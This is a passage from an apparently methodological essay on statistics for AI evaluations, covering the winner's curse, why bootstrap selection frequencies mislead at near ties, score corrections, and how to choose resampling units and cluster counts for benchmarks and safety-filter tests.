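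That gap can be very large, because the experiments set τ to 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a prompt with 40% accuracy then gets only about 1.1 times the weight of a prompt with 30%. SIREN therefore reports something close to the average of the shortlist. For Qwen2.5-7B on Math, with random search and the smallest budget, the best prompt scored 32.4%, hard selection on one held-out split gave 30.4%, and SIREN reported 21.3%. The default prompt had scored 32.5%, so a reader of SIREN's figure would conclude that tuning had greatly reduced accuracy, although a team that deployed the best prompt would probably see little change. A smaller τ would bring SIREN closer to what such a team does, but it would also bring back the problem with close options.

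Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the table mixes estimation error with differences between reporting rules, and they also compared each method with its own target. The average error was 0.22 points for the best score on all items and 0.24 for SIREN, and both were right about tuning in 165 of the 176 comparisons. Errors that small presumably come from averaging over many draws, since one test of about 1,200 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The results still suggest that the winner's curse was minor in these experiments, which used more than 1,000 questions to choose among six or ten prompts.

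The comparison with PromptEval, a method that scores a fraction of the prompt–item pairs and estimates the rest, uses the same soft-selection reference. On Math with DSPy, PromptEval's estimate was more than 8 points too low when it scored 5% of the pairs. When it scored all of them, its estimate equaled the best score on all items.

### The price of holding items back

With only 200 prompts, reserving half for the final score makes that score noisier. Root-mean-square error combines bias and random error. In the ten-filter example, the winner's score on all 200 prompts has a root-mean-square error of 3.5 points if the filters' errors are independent and 2.9 points if they have a correlation of 0.5. The held-out score has an error of 3.0 points in both cases, so splitting reduces the error little or not at all.

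The direction of the error is a better argument for splitting the data. When the same prompts are used to choose the filter and to score it, the reported failure rate is below the true rate 99.9% of the time if errors are independent and 91% of the time if their correlation is 0.5. A failure rate measured on held-out prompts is too low only about half the time. In a safety evaluation, an estimate that nearly always overstates the filter's safety does more harm than one that errs equally in both directions.

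A held-out set can still be too small to be much use. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems that repeatedly generate new candidates and keep those that score better. After 19 rounds, the gain measured on the items used for selection was too high by 10.8 points with the smallest selection set, 6.1 with the middle one and 1.8 with the largest. A separate check on 16 held-out items had almost no bias, but its typical error was 11 to 12 points. The typical error of the gain measured on the selection items was 15.5, 9.0 and 4.7 points respectively, so the 16-item check was more accurate only when the selection set was smallest. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so reducing it from 12 points to 3 would take about 256 held-out items.

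Holding items back also makes the choice less reliable. Suppose one filter is truly 3 points better than another, and the paired standard error is 2.1 points with all 200 prompts. The team will choose the better filter about 92% of the time using all the prompts, but only 84% of the time using half. Using half therefore lowers the chosen filter's performance by about a quarter of a point on average. Berman and colleagues likewise find that choosing the option with the highest average on all the data works best for minimising regret.

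Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision. The team chooses a filter on the first half and scores it on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. With ten equal filters and independent errors, this lowers the standard error from 3.0 points to about 2.4. The team may choose different filters on the two halves, so the average estimates how well a filter chosen on 100 prompts performs, which may differ from how well the filter it finally deploys performs.

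In simulations by Berman and colleagues, cross-fitting performed best when the options were similar, and the uncorrected score performed best when one option was far ahead and luck hardly affected the choice. They also warn that removing bias usually adds variance, which can leave a company unable to tell whether the winner beats the version it already uses. Corrections based on smaller resamples avoid setting items aside, but they depend on the resample size. A team that can write new prompts can choose using all the old ones and keep the new ones for the final score, as Kaplan did with new questions. For clustered tests, the new prompts should come from new families.

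## Near ties, and what a stable choice does not prove

Researchers usually resample when the leading options are close, since they rarely need to when one filter is 15 points ahead of the rest. The ordinary bootstrap is least reliable in these close cases, and it fails at exact ties for a simple mathematical reason. Every remedy requires a choice about how to treat small gaps, and that choice affects the results.

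### Why a maximum breaks the bootstrap

Suppose filters A and B have true success rates μ_A and μ_B, and consider their maximum. If A is 5 points better, a small change in A's rate changes the maximum by the same amount, and a small change in B's rate doesn't affect it. If the rates are equal, raising either one raises the maximum, but lowering only one has no effect because the other is still the maximum. The maximum therefore has a kink where the rates are equal. If equal rates change by h_A and h_B, the maximum changes by max(h_A, h_B), which is not linear in h_A and h_B.

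Berman and colleagues apply a theorem by Fang and Santos, under which the ordinary bootstrap is consistent (approaches the right answer as the data grow) only if the maximum score responds linearly to small changes in the two options' scores. It does when one option is better, but not when they tie. The name of the winner is even less smooth than the maximum score, because it changes abruptly from one option to the other.

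The bootstrap treats the observed table as the population. When two filters are equally good, one of them still nearly always has a small lead in the observed table, typically about one standard error. Every resample then comes from a population in which that filter really is better. A larger test doesn't solve this. With 100 times as many items, the standard error and the typical accidental lead both shrink to a tenth, so the lead is still about one standard error.

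### Equal options can look stable

With two options, the selection frequency is roughly Φ(z), where z is the observed gap divided by its standard error. If the options are equally good, z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The probability that A's frequency f is at most x is then

P(f ≤ x) = P(Φ(z) ≤ x) = P(z ≤ Φ⁻¹(x)) = x

The share of resamples that A wins is therefore about equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%. A wins at least 95% of resamples in about 5% of studies, and B does in another 5%, so one of two equally good filters reaches 95% in about 10% of studies. One of them wins at least 75% of resamples in about half of studies. In every study, the chance that a fresh test would lead to the same choice is still 50%.

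The calculation assumes that the analyst resamples the right unit. If the items are clustered with a design effect of 4 and the analyst resamples them individually instead of by cluster, the 10% rises to 41%.

The frequency also varies a lot when there is a real but small gap:

| True gap (standard errors) | Chance that a fresh test picks the better option | Studies in which one option wins at least 95% of resamples |
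|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 14% |
| 1 | 84% | 26% |
| 2 | 98% | 64% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 91% |

When the true gap is one standard error, the correct frequency for the better option is 84%, but half of studies would report one below 63% or above 95%.

The frequency works properly as a significance test, because a two-sided test that requires a frequency of 95% should give a false result in 10% of ties. But many readers would naturally interpret it as an estimate of how often new items would lead to the same choice, and it fails as that estimate.

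A high frequency is also weaker evidence of a real difference when ties are common. Suppose a team compares many pairs of prompts. In nine pairs out of ten, the prompts are equally good, and in the tenth, one prompt is truly two standard errors better. Among the pairs in which one prompt wins at least 95% of resamples, about 58% would be ties. A team that tests many slight variants of one prompt could easily be in this position.

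### Drawing fewer items

The usual remedy is the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which draws m items from a test of n, with m smaller than n. The observed lead stays the same, but a resample of m items has a standard error √(n/m) times as large, so the lead looks smaller next to the noise. For two options the selection frequency becomes

Φ( z × √(m/n) )

In theory, m should grow with n, but more slowly. An accidental lead then becomes negligible compared with the noise in a resample, so the frequency for each of two tied options approaches 50%. A real gap still becomes large compared with that noise, so the better option's frequency approaches 100%. Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for leaderboards in which the models form groups of exact ties separated by real gaps.

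Real tests have a fixed size, and a smaller m makes it harder to see a real difference. The formula gives these figures for a test of 500 independent items:

| Items drawn | Ties in which one option wins at least 95% of resamples | Typical frequency for an option truly 3 standard errors better |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 99.9% |
| 268 | 2.5% | 98.6% |
| 144 | 0.2% | 94.6% |
| 41 | Almost none | 80.5% |

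For 500 tasks, Xu and colleagues draw 268 items by default. This reduces false stability by three-quarters and has little effect on how stable an option with a large lead looks. Drawing 41 items nearly eliminates false stability but makes a clear winner look doubtful.

Frequencies based on fewer items no longer match the paired test's p-value, and they don't estimate what would happen on a fresh test of the full size. A study that reports them should state m.

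### Correcting the winner's score

The same resamples can be used to correct for the winner's curse. In each one, the analyst picks the winner and subtracts its score in the full data from its score in the resample. The average of these differences shows how much a winner gains from luck in a test of m items. The analyst multiplies this average by √(m/n) to convert it to a test of n items, then subtracts the result from the published score.

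For two options with equally noisy scores, it is possible to calculate how well this works. Let SE be the standard error of the paired difference, and φ(x) the height of the standard normal curve at x. If the true gap is δ standard errors, the winner's score is too high by φ(δ) × SE on average, which is 0.40 SE at a tie. The bootstrap estimates this amount as φ(z√(m/n)) × SE. Because the observed z is rarely zero, the estimate is too small at a tie, and the share of the bias that it removes on average is

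1 / √(1 + m/n)

The ordinary bootstrap, with m = n, removes 71%. Drawing 268 of 500 items removes 81%, and drawing 41 removes 96%.

Simulations by Xu and colleagues agree with these figures. They gave two models true success rates of 50% and 50.5% on 500 tasks, and the worse model won 43% of the tests. The winner's score was 1.23 points too high before correction and 0.22 points too high after, so the correction removed 82% of the bias. When the true rates were 50% and 60%, there was almost no bias to remove, but the method still subtracted 0.18 points on average. With 41 tasks per resample, it subtracted 0.82 points.

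No rule for choosing m is best in every case. Xu and colleagues set m to n^0.9 by default and compared this with other exponents in simulations of 2 to 100 models. When the true scores were spread over two standard errors, the default's typical error was within 8% of the lowest, and the ordinary bootstrap's was 4 to 13% above the lowest. When all the models tied exactly, much smaller resamples worked better, and with 100 models the default's error was about 50% above the lowest. When the scores were widely spread, the default was again close to the best.

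The sharpest comparison of methods comes from 100 synthetic leaderboards that imitate SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models whose true scores are known:

| Correction | Average overstatement left (points) | Root-mean-square error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| m-out-of-n bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Repeated half-splits | 0.06 | 1.64 |

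Empirical Bayes pulls every score towards the average of all the models. Repeated half-splits measure how far the winner's score on one half of the tasks drops on the other half, then rescale that drop to the full test. The half-splits removed nearly all the bias, but the size of their correction varied more between leaderboards than that of empirical Bayes.

The ordinary bootstrap did better here than its theoretical failure suggests. It left twice as much bias as the m-out-of-n version, but their typical errors differed by only 0.07 points. Correcting the score at all mattered much more than which bootstrap was used. This result is for the score and is only weak evidence about selection frequencies, where a tie causes larger problems.

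### Results on SWE-bench Verified

On the real SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, each of the 173 entries combines a language model with the software that lets it work as an agent. The two tied leaders scored 79.2%, and the third entry was two tasks behind with 78.8%. Xu and colleagues subtract 0.90 points from the leaders' scores, which gives 78.3%. In the resamples quoted earlier, each leader came first about 30% of the time and the third entry 26%. Those resamples had 268 tasks, so first place was probably spread over more entries than it would be on fresh tests of 500.

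The size of the leading group depends on an arbitrary setting, the share of resampled ranks that the rank intervals cover. The group has 13 entries at 80%, 15 at 90%, 24 at 95% and 29 at 99%. The data don't identify a single best entry at any of these settings.

The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks. Xu and colleagues note that seven of these increases were smaller than the 0.90-point correction, and advise developers to claim a new record only if their lead exceeds the winner's curse. That standard is too lenient for deciding whether the new leader is better. The previous leader's score was also inflated, so part of the bias cancels, but the paired difference between the two scores remains uncertain. By Wang's rule of thumb, a convincing difference is about 3.5 points.

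To test the correction on real data, the researchers split each of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times, ranked the models on one half and scored them on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the first-placed model's score from 2.38 points to 0.73, and from 1.96 to 0.18 on SWE-bench Verified. The errors before correction are about 1.4 times as large as they would be on the full benchmarks, because each half contains only half the tasks.

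The correction failed in some cases that the average does not show. On a 50-task test of instruction following, the winner's score was still 3.2 points too high after the correction. On two of the 14 benchmarks, the correction increased the error, from 0.24 to 0.61 points and from 0.22 to 0.41. In both, the leader came first in more than 94% of resamples of the full benchmark, so there was little luck to correct for. Even on SWE-bench Verified, the correction changed the second-placed model's average error from 0.66 points too high to 0.72 points too low. The method is therefore most useful for the top score on a crowded leaderboard.

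The 500 tasks come from 12 software repositories, and tasks from one repository may be easy or hard for the same models. When Xu and colleagues resampled each repository's tasks together, the correction for first place rose only from 1.12 to 1.16 points. (The 0.90 is an average over first and second place, which the two leaders share.) The ranking changed much more, with the leading group shrinking from 13 entries to four and the third entry now coming first most often, in 33.8% of resamples.

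Clustering may not be the main reason the group shrank. The clustered analysis used noise scaled to the full 500 tasks, while the original used the larger noise of a 268-task resample. That change alone would narrow the rank intervals. Because there are only 12 repositories, Xu and colleagues treat the clustered version as a stress test, and their proof does not cover it.

The proof also excludes true near ties, because it assumes that models are either exactly equal or separated by a gap that stays the same as the test grows. Neither case covers gaps about as large as the sampling error, and the researchers acknowledge that their correction can leave bias or remove too much when gaps are this size. Hard selection also performed worse at such gaps in Zhang and colleagues' simulations.

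### Which correction suits which gap

Berman and colleagues compared nine corrections in simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 people. Cross-fitting did best on average error when the treatments were similar, but for a 95% confidence interval they recommend other methods instead. They suggest sample splitting when the treatments are exactly tied, and two more specialised methods, one of them their own, when the gap is moderate.

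Their method first tests whether the observed gap is below a threshold. If it is, the analyst treats the options as tied and uses a different cutoff for the confidence interval. In their simulations with 100 people, the threshold was about 1.9 standard errors. Any such rule sometimes mistakes a real gap of one or two standard errors for a tie. Coverage is guaranteed to be correct for each fixed gap as the data grow, but at any particular sample size the interval may do worse for some gaps. The advantage of this method is that a mistake changes only the cutoff, whereas in some bootstrap methods it changes the distribution from which the analyst draws.

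Berman and colleagues found that small resamples often overcorrected, and they criticise the m-out-of-n bootstrap for being sensitive to m. But the procedure they describe omits the factor √(m/n). With 100 people and their smaller setting for m, a resample contains seven people, so the winner's luck in it is nearly four times as large as in the full data, and they subtract all of it. Their results are therefore weak evidence against the rescaled version that Xu and colleagues use.

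The results for shrinkage also differ, probably because the kinds of data differ. Empirical Bayes removed only 22% of the winner's bias on the imitation of SWE-bench Verified, where the 173 models varied so much in ability that the method lowered the top score only slightly. Berman and colleagues tested a similar method on simulated data that imitate a commercial testing platform, where 82% of the treatments have no effect. It had the lowest mean squared error when there were few treatments, but bootstrap corrections overtook it as the number grew. A team comparing small edits of one prompt has data more like the platform's, while a public leaderboard is more like SWE-bench.

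Neither study reproduces a typical safety evaluation. The treatments in Berman and colleagues' experiments have independent errors because different people receive them, whereas filters usually classify the same prompts. The synthetic leaderboards have shared task difficulty but no clusters.

### A stable choice with a misleading score

A high selection frequency can coincide with an unusually inflated score. Suppose filters A and B are equally good, but A leads by chance by 1.64 standard errors and so wins 95% of resamples. On average, half of that lead comes from A scoring too high and half from B scoring too low. With a paired standard error of 2.1 points, A's score is then about 1.7 points too high, twice the average overstatement at a tie. Because A wins so many resamples, the ordinary bootstrap subtracts only 0.2 points. An m-out-of-n bootstrap with 268 of 500 items subtracts 0.4. The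 analyst can't tell from this one table that the options are tied, so new items are the only dependable check.

Some errors persist even when sampling noise is gone. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies rules for decisions such as which city should receive a refugee family. Researchers usually can't observe what would have happened in another city, so they fit a model to predict it. They use such predictions both to choose the rule and to estimate its benefit.

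The paper gives an example in which resampling would show no variation. A treatment's dose runs from 0 to 1, and its benefit rises steadily to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then falls to zero at a dose of 1. A researcher with unlimited data fits a straight line through the origin. The line fits well, with a typical error of about 6 points, but it predicts the highest benefit, 99.5, at a dose of 1, where the true benefit is zero. Every new sample of unlimited size would produce the same line, the same choice of dose and the same wrong prediction, and splitting the data would not help.

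Bastani and colleagues also simulated a refugee-matching problem in which no rule could do better than random assignment. The usual method still gave stable estimates of employment gains of about 60%. The researchers reviewed 55 papers that chose policies from data. Of these, 53 had evaluated the policy with this kind of model, and 19 of the 53 cited stability, for example across bootstrap samples, as a reason to trust the result.

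This problem doesn't arise when a study scores every filter directly on every item, because each average is then an unbiased estimate of that filter's performance on such items. Bastani and colleagues accept that existing corrections work well in that setting, where the list of options is finite. The analogy is closer when the scores are themselves predictions, or when an AI judge consistently overrates one filter's style of answer. Every resample then contains the same error, so the filter it favours can win in all of them.

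### An unstable choice that costs little

Instability can also be harmless. When two filters are equally good, the team's regret is zero however often the choice changes. For real gaps, Berman and colleagues give a formula:

average regret = gap × Φ(−gap / SE)

A larger gap between the filters makes a wrong choice worse but less likely. The average regret is greatest when the true gap is about 0.75 standard errors. At that gap, the team picks the worse filter in 23% of tests and loses an average of 0.17 standard errors across all tests. With a paired standard error of 2.1 points, that is less than 0.4 points. In the ten-family example, where the clustered standard error was 4.3 points, it could be about 0.7 points.

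When a team is choosing between two options, a low selection frequency is often a weak reason to worry about the decision, though it is a better reason not to announce a winner. Kumar's choice of probe layer was unstable, but the instability was harmless, at least on clean data. The score corrections reduce regret only if they change which option the team picks.

This reassurance applies only to the score in the table. Two filters can have the same average even if one misses requests about weapons and the other misses requests about fraud. Switching between them would expose different people to harm without changing the average. Before calling an unstable choice harmless, a team should check that the options also perform similarly within the groups of items it cares about, and that the standard error is small compared with the loss it could accept.

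### What would settle the choice of method

The theoretical arguments show what happens at exact ties and at large gaps. Choosing a method for the gaps in between requires data for which the models' true scores are almost known. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, which is enough for the case of independent items. Researchers could treat each model's average over all the questions as its true score, draw thousands of 500-question tests, and apply every method to each one.

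Researchers would then compare the reported selection frequency with how often other tests led to the same choice, compare the corrected score with the true one, and measure regret. They should break down the results by the true gap in standard errors, especially between zero and three, because averages over a whole leaderboard mix ties with easy cases. If the m-out-of-n bootstrap were more accurate throughout that range with one setting of m, there would be a good case for making it the default. If the best setting changed with the gap, held-out items would be a safer basis for the reported score.

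A version for safety evaluations would need hundreds of scenario families, so that each small test could draw whole families that no other test used. The 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro and the 12 repositories in SWE-bench Verified are too few for this.

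## Which unit to resample and how many are needed

The number of clusters a study needs depends on the intended claim, because the claim determines the evaluation unit. Twelve repositories or 14 subjects are a small sample only if they represent others that a benchmark might have included.

### The unit follows from the claim

If a team will use a filter only on new prompts from the ten scenario families in its test, the only source of chance in the result is which prompts the team wrote. The analyst should therefore resample prompts within each family and keep all ten families in every resample. If the team expects scenarios outside those families, the choice of families is also a source of chance, and the analyst should resample whole families. In the ten-family example, where filter A led by 6 points, resampling prompts gives a standard error of 1.9 points and resampling families gives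 4.3. The scores show that A is better on those ten families, but not whether it is better on others.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, measured how much the choice of unit matters on MMLU. Each of 15 models answered 100 questions from each of 57 subjects, with every question asked in the same 100 prompt wordings, which gives 570,000 scores per model. They then ran the same paired t test with three different units, which changes the standard error of the average gap between two models but not the gap itself.

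| Unit | Number of units | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 570,000 | Models clearly separated |
| Prompt wording | 100 | Much the same |
| Subject | 57 | Ranks overlap, and three models could each be fourth |

The models' relative strength varies more between subjects than between wordings. The subject analysis has wider intervals not just because it has the fewest units, since the models were still clearly separated when Neuhof and Benjamini repeated the wording analysis with only 57 wordings. Within a single subject, the models' relative strength varied more between questions than between wordings.

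Some of the separated models were very close in accuracy. When the researchers tested for differences of more than 2 points, the rank intervals overlapped whichever unit they used. They also found 27 subjects on which almost no models could be told apart, and suggest ranking the models on the other 30. That is reasonable for finding where the models differ, but it would exaggerate how much they are likely to differ on a new subject.

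A buyer with one new task in mind needs a different kind of interval. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini calculate a model's rank interval on each task, then combine a low quantile of the lower ends with a high quantile of the upper ends. If the new task comes from the same population as the old ones, the combined interval contains the model's rank on that task with a stated probability. In simulations, adding tasks did not narrow these intervals, because the intervals reflect how much ranks vary from task to task. The guaranteed probability can also be low. On TabArena, which compares 44 prediction models on 51 datasets, it is only 45% with the chosen settings.

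### Fixed categories or a sample of categories

In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017, revised 2022), Abadie, Athey and colleagues argue that whether to cluster depends on how researchers collected the data. Clustering is necessary if researchers sampled only some of the clusters they want to describe, or if they assigned treatments to whole clusters. When every filter judges every prompt, only the first reason applies. Many analysts instead cluster whenever results within a group are correlated, and choose the broadest groups they can. Abadie, Athey and colleagues object that this rule can't explain why economists cluster by state but not by age or gender.

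In their simulation, clustering makes the standard error far too large. A population of 10 million people is divided into 100 equal clusters. A treatment raises the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowers it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect is zero. The sample is a random 1% of the people and includes people from every cluster. The clustered standard error is more than ten times the ordinary one, and its intervals contain the true effect far more often than 95% of the time, while the ordinary intervals are accurate. Researchers can tell from the data that clustering would change the standard error, but not whether they should cluster.

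The case for treating benchmark categories as fixed is similar. Suppose a company's content policy names seven kinds of harm and the test covers all seven, so there are no other kinds to generalise to. A resample of categories might leave out weapons and count fraud three times, which would simulate a policy the company doesn't have. The resulting interval would be needlessly wide, and the company might keep a worse filter because the better one's lead did not look significant.

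Most people use MMLU to find out which model has more general knowledge, rather than to learn about its 57 particular subjects, and 57 other subjects might have served just as well. Treating the subjects as fixed gives a precise comparison of the models on those subjects alone, which few readers need. Neither the subjects nor the questions were drawn at random, so the objection that resampling imitates a draw that never took place applies to both and doesn't favour treating the subjects as fixed.

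The choice of resampling unit can change a study's conclusions, as it did for Kotawala's MMLU-Pro ranking and for one of Yang and Chen's three surviving claims. A practical test is whether another cluster could have replaced one in the study without changing what the study is about. MMLU's subjects pass this test if the claim is about general knowledge, but the categories of a written policy do not.

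Safety tests often contain both kinds of group, because the harm categories are fixed but the scenario families within them are only examples. In that case, the analyst should keep every category in each resample and draw families within each category.

Some studies fall between the two cases because they cover a large part of a small population. Survey statisticians multiply the variance that comes from differences between clusters by

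1 − t/T

where t is the number of clusters in the study and T is the number in the population. Covering every cluster makes this factor zero, which is the fixed-category view. Covering a few out of thousands leaves it close to one. If a study draws eight of ten repositories and wants to describe only those ten, four-fifths of the between-repository variance disappears.

### Resampling more than one level

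A safety test may have repeated answers to each prompt and several prompts from each source. With S sources, I items per source and K answers per item, the variance of an average is

σ²_source / S + σ²_item / (S × I) + σ²_answer / (S × I × K)

In the variance of the average, each level's variance is divided by the total number of units at that level, and the source level always has the fewest. Suppose sources account for 20% of the variance of a single answer, items for 50% and random variation between answers for 30%. With 10 sources, 20 items per source and 5 answers per item, sources contribute 88% of the variance of the average. Doubling the number of answers per item would reduce that variance by less than 1%, while doubling the number of sources would halve it.

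With one answer per item, sources contribute more to the sampling variance than items do only when each source has more than (1 − ICC)/ICC items. This threshold is four items for an ICC of 0.2 and 19 for an ICC of 0.05.

A nested bootstrap resamples every level in turn, drawing sources, then items within each drawn source, then answers to each drawn item. It usually gives intervals that are too wide. The observed source averages already differ partly because each source has a limited number of items, so drawing whole sources includes the item noise, and drawing items again within each source adds it a second time. With an ICC of 0.2, the standard error becomes about 8% too large when there are 20 items per source and 16% too large when there are five. Drawing whole sources and leaving their contents intact avoids this error.

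*TraceDance* (2026) builds benchmarks from records of real AI agent deployments and compares nine models by resampling its 107 benchmarks 5,000 times. Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of resamples, with a lead of 4.2 points and an interval from 1.7 to 6.6. The next four models could each hold any, or nearly any, rank from second to fifth. Resampling the test cases within each benchmark as well made the intervals only slightly wider, and the same three groups of models remained separate.

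When sources contain very few items, the choice of level matters less than the total number of items. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 40 known software vulnerabilities in 25 systems, with three tasks for each vulnerability: detecting, exploiting and patching it. An analyst who wants to generalise to new systems would resample whole systems, keeping all the vulnerabilities and tasks in each one together. For any one type of task, there are only 1.6 vulnerabilities per system on average. If they were spread evenly, even perfect correlation within systems would multiply the variance by just 1.6. The small total is a bigger limitation, since the three best agents at patching fixed 36, 36 and 35 of the 40 vulnerabilities (90%, 90% and 87.5%).

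Levels can also cross instead of nesting. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, studied whether a model that keeps giving the same answer is more likely to be correct. Fifty-three graduate students wrote their own prompts and collected 50 answers to each of the many questions they were assigned. Many of these questions were assigned to several students.

Ding's main bootstrap resamples students, then questions within each student. This accounts for a student's prompt affecting all of that student's results, but it treats a question shared by two students as two unrelated questions. Ding therefore ran a second bootstrap that resamples questions and keeps all the results for each question drawn.

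Resampling students and resampling questions led to the same main finding. On a science test, answer consistency was less closely related to correctness for gpt-4.1 than for the smaller gpt-4.1-mini. The difference in correlation was −0.18 (interval −0.31 to −0.03) when Ding resampled students and −0.15 (−0.27 to −0.03) with questions resampled instead. Leaving out any single student did not change the conclusion.

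Resampling students and resampling questions lead to different conclusions about whether asking a model to reason step by step strengthens that relationship. The estimated increase was 0.12 either way, but the interval ran from −0.03 to 0.27 when students were resampled and from 0.02 to 0.24 when questions were. Someone who reported only the second interval, which excludes zero, would have claimed a significant effect.

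A fully crossed bootstrap draws students and questions separately, then uses the results for each drawn student on each drawn question. It suits a complete grid, such as Neuhof and Benjamini's wordings and questions, better than it suits Ding's data, where an average of 2.5 students answered each question under each condition. It has a drawback similar to the nested bootstrap's, because in a complete grid it counts the noise specific to each combination about three times. This matters little if that noise is a small part of the total.

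### Why few clusters give narrow intervals

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, warn that standard clustered tests can find false differences too often with five to 30 clusters. There are two main reasons. The analyst measures each cluster's deviation from the average of the same clusters, which makes the deviations a little too small. The standard error is also estimated from only a few clusters, and when it happens to be too low, the interval is too narrow.

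For clusters of equal size with roughly normal averages, it's possible to calculate how often an ordinary 95% interval contains the true value. The interval here is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 bootstrap standard errors:

| Clusters | Actual coverage | Extra width needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 58% |
| 10 | 90% | 22% |
| 20 | 93% | 10% |
| 40 | 94% | 5% |

Coverage can be lower on real benchmarks. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew small tests from larger collections and checked how often each interval contained the score on the full collection. One collection was GSM-Symbolic, which turns each school mathematics problem into a template and generates variants with different details. With ten templates and ten variants of each, a bootstrap of whole templates had 85% coverage. The ten templates were divided among three difficulty levels, which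 left only three or four per level. On SWE-bench Verified, coverage was 91% with eight repositories, 82% with four and 53% with two. It was zero with one, because every resample returns the same repository and the interval has no width.

The simplest remedy is to apply the two corrections from the ten-family example. For G clusters, these are a factor of √(G/(G − 1)) and a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. They widen the interval by the amount in the table, but still rely on clusters of similar size and roughly normal averages.

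A studentized bootstrap estimates the critical values from the data. In each resample of clusters, the analyst calculates

t* = (d̄* − d̄) / SE*

where SE* is the clustered standard error in that resample. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of t* then replace −1.96 and 1.96. Some resamples have a small SE* by chance and so give extreme values of t*, which widens the interval to allow for errors in the standard error. Cameron and colleagues tested methods of this kind, whose error rates should in theory approach the intended level faster as clusters are added. With only a handful of clusters, a resample may consist mostly of copies of one of them, and t* becomes erratic.

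The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every cluster in each artificial dataset. To test whether two filters are equally good, the analyst reverses the sign of every paired difference in a randomly chosen set of clusters, recalculates the t statistic, and counts how often it is at least as large as the original. In the ten-family example, this gives a p-value of 0.25, compared with 0.19 from the t test. With G clusters there are 2^G ways to choose the signs, so a two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/2^G. With five clusters the minimum is 0.0625, so no result could be significant at the 5% level, even if one filter won in every cluster.

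Analysts can also drop each cluster in turn and recalculate the gap. In the ten-family example, filter A's lead falls from 6 points to 3.3 when its most favourable family is dropped. This shows whether a result depends on one cluster, but it doesn't give an interval with a stated coverage. None of these methods directly corrects a selection frequency, so a frequency from five or ten clusters tends to make the choice look too stable.

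### A narrow interval from five datasets

A cluster bootstrap can give a reassuringly narrow interval even with five clusters. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) compares methods for estimating, from past records, how well a rule for allocating a limited treatment would have worked. On five datasets, inverse propensity scoring had a relative error 0.015 higher on average than doubly robust estimation. Resampling the datasets gave an interval from 0.005 to 0.027 for the difference.

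Li warns that this interval is narrow because the gaps are similar, not because five clusters contain much information. An interval from such a bootstrap can't extend beyond the lowest and highest of the five dataset averages, so it shows little about how much a sixth dataset might differ. Li adds that one of the five is so small and noisy that the number of informative datasets is closer to four.

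The published medians give even more reason for caution. The gap between the two methods is 0.037 on the IHDP dataset and at most 0.016 on the others, and the methods' order is reversed on one dataset. Leaving out IHDP roughly halves the average gap. As a rough check, applying the correction for five clusters widens Li's interval to about −0.002 to 0.032, which includes zero.

### Predicting precision before the test

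Collecting more clusters works better than correcting for having too few. Qiu's main question was whether researchers can predict, before they run a test, how much precision they would lose by taking the same number of problems from fewer sources. On GSM-Symbolic, every test had 100 problems:

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
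| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% |

The ordinary interval was about equally wide in all four designs, even though the score varied more than three times as much in the fourth as in the first. Templates accounted for about three-quarters of the variance in how often the model solved a problem, so extra variants added little.

Qiu predicted these differences by estimating the ICC from a pilot on 15 of the original problems, then tested the prediction on templates from the other 85. With the pilot's ICC of 0.74, the textbook design effect predicts that the standard deviation with ten templates will be 2.77 times as large as with 100. The measured ratio was 3.52. Most of the gap arose because the 100-template test used a large share of the available templates, which made its score unusually stable. Correcting for this with the factor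 1 − t/T raised the prediction to 3.49. These figures are medians over 20 random splits, and individual predictions were off by up to 16%.

On SWE-bench Verified, the pilot can use the public results of earlier systems instead of new runs. Ten randomly chosen systems were enough to predict the loss of precision for a typical system among the other 119, and three were nearly as good. Repositories matter much less than templates, with an ICC of about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark. Drawing repositories with equal probability also made the average score 3 to 4 points too low.

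Qiu's planning rule has four steps:

1. Fix the mix of subjects and difficulty levels, then identify the sources that would still vary from one test to another.
2. Estimate the ICC from earlier systems' results, or from a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources.
3. Predict the standard deviation for each affordable combination of sources and problems, allowing for small populations, and choose one that meets the target.
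4. After the test, multiply the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (m − 1) × ICC), where m is the number of problems per source.

The last step restored coverage to between 93% and 98% in the tests with few sources, including those where the cluster bootstrap had failed, because the pilot supplies information about sources that aren't in the test. The step didn't work for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage was as low as 76%.

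The first step matters because the formula fits any grouping that explains variance. On another mathematics test, Qiu grouped problems by subject and difficulty, and the formula predicted the loss of precision fairly well. But those groups were not shared sources, and keeping the same mix of groups in every test eliminated the loss.

### Ten families of 20 or 40 families of five

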